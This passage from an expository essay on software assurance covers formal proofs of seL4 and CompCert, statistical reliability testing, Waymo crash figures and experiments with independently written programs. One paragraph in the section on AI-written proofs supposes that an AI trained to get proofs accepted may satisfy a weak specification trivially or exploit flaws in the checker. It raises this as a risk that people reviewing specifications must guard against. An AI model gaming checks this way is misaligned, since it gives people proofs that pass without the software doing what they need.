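In 2009 a team in Australia completed the kind of proof that De Millo and colleagues had considered impossible. The proof was for the seL4 kernel, the part of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification says. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and a computer checked it. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of methods and tools. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and verification found another 144.

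The team stated that it had assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that started the kernel were right. By 2013, researchers had extended the proof to the machine code for one type of processor, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

Other assumptions are harder to remove. A later proof showed that seL4 can stop one program from reading another's secrets, but it did not cover what a program can learn by measuring how long operations take. In 2018 researchers disclosed the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which obtain secrets from ordinary processors partly by measuring such timings. Most proofs rely on descriptions of processors that leave out timing, so they cannot rule out such attacks.

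The proof was still useful in practice. In an American military research programme, professional attackers got full control of one part of the software on an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4, but could not break out of it to interfere with the rest. This was only one trial against one team, but it tested the real machine rather than just a description of it.

The evidence is better for CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France. They proved that the machine instructions it produces do what the original program specifies. Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues at the University of Utah then tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, runs them through several compilers and compares the results. Their 2011 paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers they tested.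 The newest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they found no case of silently wrong instructions, although they used about six years of processor time looking.

Earlier versions of CompCert contained errors in parts that the proof did not cover. CompCert also once produced an instruction containing a number too large for the space the processor allowed, because the formal description of the processor left out this limit. A later stage of the translation caught the mistake, but it shows that even a formal description of a manufactured chip with a published manual can omit something that matters.

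In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for such omissions in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers work together over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results.

| Where the bug was | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
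| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, disks and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols for coordinating the computers | 0 |

Some of the connecting code failed because the network behaved in ways the proofs had assumed it would not. In Chapar, for example, the network could deliver the same message twice, which made the system break its own rules for keeping data consistent. The zero in the last row is impressive, because these protocols are notoriously hard to get right. But users need the whole system to work, and a bug in the unverified part can still make it fail.

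Proof therefore gives adequate grounds for relying on a program to meet its specification, provided the stated assumptions hold. This is worth more than Smith's phrase "relative consistency" suggests. A proof would probably have prevented the overdoses at Tyler and Yakima, but it would have helped much less with the requirements errors that Lutz found in NASA's spacecraft.

### Proofs written by AI

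Few organisations can devote 20 person-years to verifying 8,700 lines of code. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that labour, and they don't need to be trustworthy, because a separate program checks every step. If a language model produces 99 invalid proofs and one valid one, the checker will accept only the valid one.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically; 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and 27 per cent in Lean, which usually requires more of the proof to be written out. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. These figures are best read as a minimum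 because AI has improved a great deal since then, though most of the tasks are far smaller than an operating system.

In this benchmark the models received the specification. If that specification had been Smith's first attempt at specifying factoring, a model could have passed by returning 1 and C as the factors of C. Training a system to get its proofs accepted favours such answers, because they are usually the easiest to find. The system might also exploit a fault in the checker, like the two that Fonseca and colleagues found in verification tools. It therefore becomes more important for people to read the specification carefully as proofs become easier to produce.

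AI can write specifications too. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on writing the code, the specification and the proof for 189 programming tasks. The best model got only about half of the specifications right. The researchers could check them against correct specifications that people had already written for each task. A new system has no such specification to compare against, and a second AI system that checks the specification may make the same mistake as the first. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that the difficulty would move from writing proofs to defining what the software should do.

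Other researchers want proofs about AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a very low chance of serious harm.

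This proposal addresses Smith's objection more openly than earlier work did, because it makes the world model a separate part that people can inspect and criticise. The model can also include uncertainty, so designers don't have to assume they know exactly what will happen. But the proof still establishes only what follows if the model is good enough. For a driverless car, someone would have to describe mathematically what a stopped school bus looks like to a camera in every kind of weather, and how children behave near one. A large model learned from data might do this better than a person could, but it would itself be a learned system, and nobody could list its mistakes.

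## What testing can show, and how long it takes

A proof covers every input, but it applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold. Testing runs the real program on a real machine, so it can expose a wrong assumption, but each test covers only one input. Statistical testing partly makes up for this. Testers draw inputs at random, in roughly the proportions the system will meet in use, and estimate from the results how often it is likely to fail. Borning and Parnas thought no feasible amount of testing could justify relying on the systems that worried them. The statistics make it possible to calculate how much testing would be enough.

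### How a program can have a chance of failing

A program normally does the same thing every time it starts in the same state and gets the same input. In use, though, its surroundings supply inputs that nobody can predict, so the system's failures arrive at random and can be given a probability, such as one in 1,000. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, accepted in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that such a probability makes little sense for software on its own, which is simply correct or incorrect.

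The situations that a reactor's protection system might face can be pictured as a million balls in an urn, all equally likely to be drawn. The program always gets the same 1,000 situations wrong. Its behaviour isn't random, but nobody knows which ball will come out next, so the chance of a failure on the next draw is one in 1,000. Ladkin uses this picture in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*. In the later *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) answer people who think that deterministic software rules out statistics by pointing out that being deterministic is different from being predictable.

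A program's chance of failure depends on the inputs it receives as well as on the program itself. The Therac-25's fault at Tyler appeared only when operators made corrections quickly, so the same machine would have been safer in a hospital where people typed slowly. In an email discussion, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), the engineer Nick Tudor objected that software has no reliability because it isn't random, though its environment may be. Bev Littlewood, of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, suggested speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". He admitted that this was a bit clumsy, but it is accurate, and it explains why a test is worth little unless its inputs resemble real use.

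### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate of r per hour. Its chance of getting through one hour is 1 − r. Its chance of getting through T hours in a row is (1 − r)^T, which for small r is very close to e^(−rT). The tester wants T to be long enough that a system this bad would probably fail during the test. The usual convention allows it a 5 per cent chance of slipping through:

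e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r.

If the system runs for T hours without failing, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than r.

To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours, a system must run for about 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years. Ten copies running side by side would take about four months. For one failure in a billion hours, the test takes about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, and even a thousand copies would need 342 years. These times assume no failures. If r is the claimed failure rate per hour, one failure raises the total from about 3/r to 4.7/r hours, and if programmers then change the software to remove the fault, the count starts again.

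Here, 95 per cent confidence describes how well the test catches bad systems. Suppose a factory makes only bad systems, all with failure rates slightly above r. About one in 20 will pass the test anyway, and the tester will claim 95 per cent confidence in each of those. To know the probability that a particular system is good, the tester needs some other information about it.

The same formula applies to systems that act only on demand, if r is the chance of failure per demand and T is the number of demands. At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Sizewell B's safety case needed about 4,600 simulated demands. The more serious version of the weak claim, that no feasible test before use could supply adequate grounds, is therefore false for a protection system that may fail once in 1,000 demands, but true, at least of testing alone, for a system that may fail only once in a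 billion hours.

Testing a computer's judgement for launch on warning would be slow but possible, though only with peacetime alarms. American officers met to discuss a possible attack about 100 times a year in 1979 and 1980. At 100 cases a year, it would take 30 years to test the computer on about 3,000 cases, and it would have to judge them all correctly to support an error rate of one in 1,000. Even then, the test would not show how often the computer would make mistakes in a crisis.

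### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known requirement of this kind comes from civil aviation. In an advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1A, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called for less than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this strict requirement reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once. (The calculation implies about 100 million flying hours.) An aircraft has many critical systems, and if ten of them only just met the requirement, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the fleet over that period would be almost two in three.

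Some requirements are even stricter. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours. Testing that requirement would take 342 million years.

The FAA's figure left out software faults. The aviation bodies that wrote the guidelines for aircraft software had looked for a way to estimate the probability of such faults and found none they could trust, so they set no number and gave guidance on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the FAA's limit came from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it had to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

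### Waiting for one failure

Butler and Finelli began with an even stricter requirement, no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in ten billion hours. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure, because a direct estimate of the rate requires at least one.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
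|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Only the first two rows are realistic, because these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies. A single failure also gives only a very rough estimate. A good estimate requires several failures, which take longer to observe.

Testing takes much less time if a system seldom receives an input and testers can try each input quickly. For a system that receives one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second each, Butler and Finelli estimate 16 days. For flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, the time is again more than a million years. Reactor protection systems are closer to the first case because they seldom have to act. In a few weeks, testers can simulate more emergencies than a reactor will ever have.

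Programmers usually fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models. These models predict how reliable a program has become from the times between failures as programmers remove its faults. The hope was that testers could extrapolate from those times instead of waiting.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six successive versions. On a logarithmic scale, the six points lay roughly on a straight line. They extended the line to the rate they needed, about three failures in a million billion inputs, and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach it. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across all six programs, finding the last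 fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Even these figures favor the models, because they depend on the line staying straight for another 17 faults, which nobody could check. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the requirement to a level they can test or give up trying to confirm it by experiment. They argued that using several versions of a program does not avoid this choice, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently.

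### Why debugging gets slower

Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in failures recorded during testing of a command and control system. At intervals, they estimated the average time to the next failure and compared it with the total time testers had run the program.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
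| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, running time grew almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so programmers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

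A repair can also make a program worse. Most growth models assume that every repair works, or that the bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini thought this assumption was unacceptable for safety-critical systems, because there is no limit to the harm a new fault might do. They saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. So even a tester who uses a growth model eventually has to decide how much confidence a failure-free run justifies.

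### Starting from near-ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revise it as they see evidence. This gives a probability that a particular program will keep working, which a confidence level does not provide.

Someone who knows almost nothing about a program might begin by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, a rate of r becomes less plausible by a factor of e^(−rt), so high rates lose much more than low ones. Averaging over all the rates with these weights gives the probability of another s hours without failure:

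t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of running for another million. A tester would have to watch it run for a billion hours before it had an even chance of running for a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was rather unrealistic to treat all failure rates as equally plausible, because engineers usually know something about how the software was written. They therefore also worked backwards from the required reliability to what a person must have believed before testing. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the program has passed a test of 1,000 hours. A person who now thinks the program meets the requirement must already have put that chance at 45.8 per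 cent before the test. The test added only about four percentage points.

### What other evidence can add

That earlier confidence might come from a record of success with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated it with a standard rule. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and people know nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. This figure is optimistic because it assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. The company must also know that the earlier products succeeded, and it will rarely have enough experience to know this if success means ultra-high reliability.

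A 90 per cent probability that a program has no faults is useful even when the requirement allows only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, because a program without faults never fails, however long it runs. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes a theory of certification that starts with confidence that a program is free of faults and derives a cautious prediction of how long the program will run without failing.

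If inspectors are 90 per cent sure that an aircraft's program has no faults, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will not fail during the life of the fleet, even if they assume that a faulty program would certainly fail. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about the same chance of going 30 years without a failure if the failure rate is one in a billion hours.

A period of failure-free use makes the prediction better. The inspectors still don't know how often the program would fail if it did have a fault, so they choose the failure rate that gives the worst prediction. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. A very high rate isn't the worst choice, because a program that bad would almost certainly have failed already. A very low rate isn't either, because the program would seldom fail later. Let p be the probability that the program has no faults, and y the probability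 that a faulty one would have survived the t hours so far. The probability of surviving another t hours is then

(p + (1 − p)y²)/(p + (1 − p)y).

If an assessor is 90 per cent sure before testing that a system has no faults, and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is at least 97.4 per cent. The chance is lowest when a faulty system would have about a 49 per cent chance of surviving any t hours. For an assessor who started from near-ignorance, the same test gave only an even chance.

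The mathematics is sound, but the prediction depends heavily on the inspectors' figure of 90 per cent, and it is hard to know whether such a judgement is accurate. In 2014 Rushby and colleagues were still proposing to test their theory by experiment. "No faults" must also mean no faults in the specification, such as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

Proof could justify a high starting probability in some cases. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. CompCert suggests that it now can for a few.

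### The objection that software has no failure rate

Some engineers think these calculations should not be applied to software at all. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argued this in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an article in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's journal. The usual models assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, and they argued that this is seldom true.

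One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter on every run. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and then fails. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. That is more than enough, by the formula, to claim a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, but the program would have failed the next day.

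Littlewood and Strigini replied in a letter, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), that the second example was a textbook mistake. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, the tester has to test it on a proper sample of the dates on which people will use it. Ladkin answered the first example similarly in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022). Before using this kind of statistics, testers must define what counts as one trial, and the outcome of a trial must not depend on earlier ones. Programmers usually ensure this independence by clearing the memory before each run, but a counter that keeps its value between runs violates it.

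These replies are right, but they help only testers who know about the counter or the date. Ladkin himself recounts an experiment in which researchers took a ship through part of the North Sea where jamming had made GPS signals unusable. The ship's radar stopped working. Its manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on GPS time signals. Ladkin concludes that developers must understand exactly what their system takes as input. This is good advice, but they can't learn from a long run without failures whether they have followed it.

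Daniels and Tudor also denied that running a million copies for an hour each is as good a test as running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin thought the two were equivalent, or very nearly. He is right about systems that start afresh for each demand. But Daniels and Tudor have the stronger argument for systems that run continuously, because a million one-hour tests would probably have missed the Patriot battery's clock error, which grew over days of continuous use.

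The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may work for a simple software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs. Littlewood and Strigini defend their use for reactor protection, where a demand may come a year after the previous one and is unlikely to be affected by it. Nobody in the exchange thinks statistics can confirm ultra-high reliability before a system enters service.

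For aircraft, Daniels and Tudor would rely on the industry's software standard and its record. They say nobody in almost 30 years has blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on software developed to that standard failing to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini were also impressed by the record, but pointed out that citing it is itself a statistical argument, and a vague one. To make the argument properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show how many systems had achieved the required reliability, and that following the standard was the reason. The record also excludes accidents caused by bad requirements, such as Warsaw and the 737 MAX.

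Ladkin gives a practical reason not to abandon statistics. A colleague's company makes industrial sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. The software predates the current international standard, which would require the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical system. The new program would comply with the standard but have no record of use. Engineers who refuse to count failure-free experience have no good way to explain why the old program might be safer.

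### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test of these methods because they cover enormous distances and can be compared with human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to miles instead of hours. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

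Because real cars crash, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel for their death rate to be estimated to within 20 per cent. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years, with 96 deaths. They concluded that test-driving could not establish safety before the public started using the cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

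Far more driverless cars are on the road now. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in and around Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with its estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026, a difference far too large to be luck. A bad estimate of human crashes could account for part of it, since many crashes go unreported and Waymo is judging its own product. But even if human drivers would have had a third fewer crashes than Waymo estimates, its cars would have had 73 per cent fewer than they would. eWeek's *Waymo’s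 Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the streets where the cars operate.

Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, but this figure is based on much smaller numbers. By March 2026, after 220 million miles, the reduction was 94 per cent, or 45 crashes (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). So human drivers would have had about 48 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had about three. This is still good evidence, but it is not a separate result for deaths, because the category combines them with serious injuries.

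At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles. Waymo has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving its cars, even one that another driver caused. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, because the death rate for human drivers may be different in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers there have about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles, roughly five times the national rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used.

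Cars that seriously injure far fewer people probably kill fewer too. But this inference would be wrong if driverless cars had a rare, usually fatal kind of accident that human drivers don't have. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because catastrophic crashes are rare and the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Software updates make the inference harder. According to Daniels and Tudor, a reliability claim applies only to the tested version of the software, on the same hardware and in the same conditions. After any change, testing has to start again unless someone can justify keeping the old results. Waymo updated its software after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. In July 2026 it was also testing a new model of car and preparing to operate without a human driver in four more cities. Under a strict version of this rule, the 270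 million miles would not count as evidence about the cars now on the road.

This is too strict for injuries, because new evidence arrives quickly. Alvarez reports that Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Over four weeks at that mileage, human drivers would have about 61 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have about 11 at their average rate so far. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo could find out within a month. To support the claim about deaths again, Waymo would need about 16 months of driving at that weekly mileage with no software changes and no deaths.

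Test results from before an update may still be useful, because engineers may have good reasons to think the new version is no worse, but someone has to justify that belief.

A rate per mile can also hide a situation that the software handles badly every time. Cars rarely encounter stopped school buses, and even dozens of illegal passes don't affect the injury rate if nobody is hurt. The formula also assumes that failures happen independently, but the San Francisco power cut made many of Waymo's cars stop at once. A fault that only such an event triggers could remain hidden through 270 million ordinary miles, then appear in hundreds of cars on the same evening.

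## Whether independent copies make a system safe

At Sizewell B's pace of five minutes a test, engineers would need about 44 years to show with 99 per cent confidence that a protection system fails no more than once in a million demands. They could instead install two systems and let either one shut down the reactor. Showing that each fails no more than once in 1,000 demands would take about 16 days of testing per system. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

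### Spare parts and copied mistakes

The shortcut of assuming that copies fail independently works well for parts that wear out, because a worn bearing in one pump doesn't affect the pump next to it. Butler and Finelli thought it reasonable to assume that computers break down independently if engineers house them separately, give each its own power supply, isolate them electrically and shield them from their surroundings.

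Engineers often use three computers and take a majority vote, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Suppose each computer fails independently with probability p. There are three pairs of computers, and each pair fails together with probability p². The sum, 3p², triple-counts the case in which all three fail, which has probability p³, so the chance of a system failure is 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion.

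Copying a program also copies its faults. On Ariane 5 the backup unit ran the same software as the active one, so it shut down for the same reason.

Identical copies can still help in some cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and tolerated 82 per cent of the failures that software caused. Many faults cause trouble only when the computer's memory and timing are in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. Running the copies out of step would not have saved Ariane 5, because both units were measuring the same flight and the number was too large for either to handle.

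### Several programs and a vote

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and uses the majority answer. The best-known advocate was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles. He suggested that several programs written without the usual testing might together be highly reliable, and cheaper than one good program. There was also a suggestion to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

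Two programs are enough if the system can respond safely when they disagree. The Airbus A310 used two to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much for too long. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement turned the signals red. Nobody had to work out which program was right. But comparing the programs could not reveal an error if both gave the same wrong answer.

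### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The task, a very small part of missile defence, came from an aerospace company. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

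The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years.

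Six of the programs Knight and Leveson tested never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, there would have been only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

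The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is correct in pure mathematics, but a computer rounds its numbers, so the programs went wrong when the angles were nearly equal. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so one lecturer's bad advice can't explain them.

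### The criticism and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that this was not proper N-version programming. They thought the programs were too small, the testing inadequate and the working methods casual. In their own experiment, six teams had written programs in six languages, and only one pair of identical faults had turned up among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

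Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test. A voter compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs and found that quite different faults could make two programs fail together. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They added that the group's 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

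NASA organised a similar study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with 20 programs from four universities. The group, which included Kelly himself, again rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson were right about independence, because their critics had no contrary measurements. The critics were fair to object to the size of the programs, which were at most about 1,000 lines long. It is less clear that professionals would have done better than students. Knight and Leveson suspected that students' mistakes might be more random than professionals', and one participant with more than ten years' experience wrote a program that tended to fail on the same inputs as a beginner's.

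The experiment also showed that N-version programming can improve reliability. Single programs failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took a vote, the average fell to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been about one. Voting therefore made the system about 17 times more reliable on average, far less than the several hundred times predicted by assuming independence. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

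One version of the 1986 paper recommends delaying the use of N-version programming in crucial systems until there is more evidence. The wording quoted in the reply limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence. The narrower advice fits the results better.

### Why separate programmers fail together

The students could make the same mistakes without copying from one another. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that independently written programs can fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

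Suppose a great many programmers write a program for the same task, and let q be the share of their programs that fail on a given input. If someone picks two of these programs at random, both fail on that input with probability q². To find how often they fail together in use, one averages q² over all the inputs, and a standard identity splits this average in two:

mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q.

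The term (mean of q)² is the figure people get by assuming independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely in a real task.

Suppose q, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest. The mean of q is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, so each program fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. But the mean of q² is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so they fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often. If one program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the other has a one in ten chance of failing on it too.

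Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to bring the chance of failure below one in a billion. In their example, each program failed on average once in 5,000 inputs, and even the hardest inputs caused only one program in ten to fail. Five programs would have been enough if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model 17 were needed.

Adding programs can make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a single program fails on it with probability 0.6, but a majority vote of three independently written programs fails with probability 0.648, and larger groups fail more often. Eckhardt and Lee thought such inputs highly unlikely to dominate, but even a few of them limit how reliable a system can be, however many programs it uses.

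Engineers cannot use this model to calculate the reliability of a particular system, because they would need a large number of programmers to write the same program. The model also describes an average pair of programs, and a given pair may happen to fail on completely different inputs. To find out, engineers have to test the pair together, which takes as long as testing any other system of the same reliability. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that independence would imply about one joint failure in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million hours, engineers could test the pair for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

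### Making the programs different on purpose

Instead of hoping that teams will differ, a manager can make them use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. An input now has two difficulties, a for programmers who use one method and b for those who use the other. The chance that a program of each kind fails on the same input is

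mean of (a × b) = (mean of a) × (mean of b) + covariance of a and b.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard with one method tend to be easy with the other. In the example above, suppose the second method also has a failure rate of 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs, but a different 1 per cent. The two programs then never fail together. In theory, therefore, two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood found the same in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* with a related model.

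A manager cannot work out from the mathematics which methods to choose. Using different programming languages would have done little to help the students who forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. If all the teams work from the same specification, using different methods does not protect against a mistake in it.

Airbus used deliberately different programs in the flight controls of the A320, although the aircraft's certification did not depend on them. Boeing decided against this for the 777, because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted conversations between its software and system engineers. Those conversations are an important way to find mistakes in requirements. Boeing's reason is a good one, since these mistakes cause many of the serious problems that remain after testing. Both aircraft use more than one type of processor, which guards against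 design faults in the chips.

By 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophe attributed to software design faults in a system with diverse programs. This is weak evidence that diversity helps, because the individual programs were probably very reliable anyway. They still thought diversity was reasonable insurance, since even a good development process sometimes produces an unusually bad program.

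### A simple system behind a complex one

The fixed circuits that back up Sizewell B's computers can't share a coding fault with them, and they are simple enough for engineers to check very thoroughly. The engineers may so have good reason to think the circuits have no design faults at all, which is different from thinking that they seldom fail.

Suppose tests have shown that the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands, and engineers judge that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the simple one contains any design fault. Leaving breakdowns aside, a system without design faults never fails, so both systems can fail together only if the simple one has a fault and the complex one fails on the demand. Whether the simple system has a fault was settled when it was built, so a hard demand can't make a fault more likely. Engineers can therefore multiply the two probabilities, which puts the chance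 of a joint failure at one in a million at most. They couldn't do this if "one in 1,000" were the simple system's failure rate, because both systems might then fail on the same difficult demands.

The argument depends on the engineers' judgement, and both systems might still fail in an accident that nobody had thought of. But confidence in a few circuits is much easier to justify than confidence in another large program.

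### The backup that delayed the space shuttle

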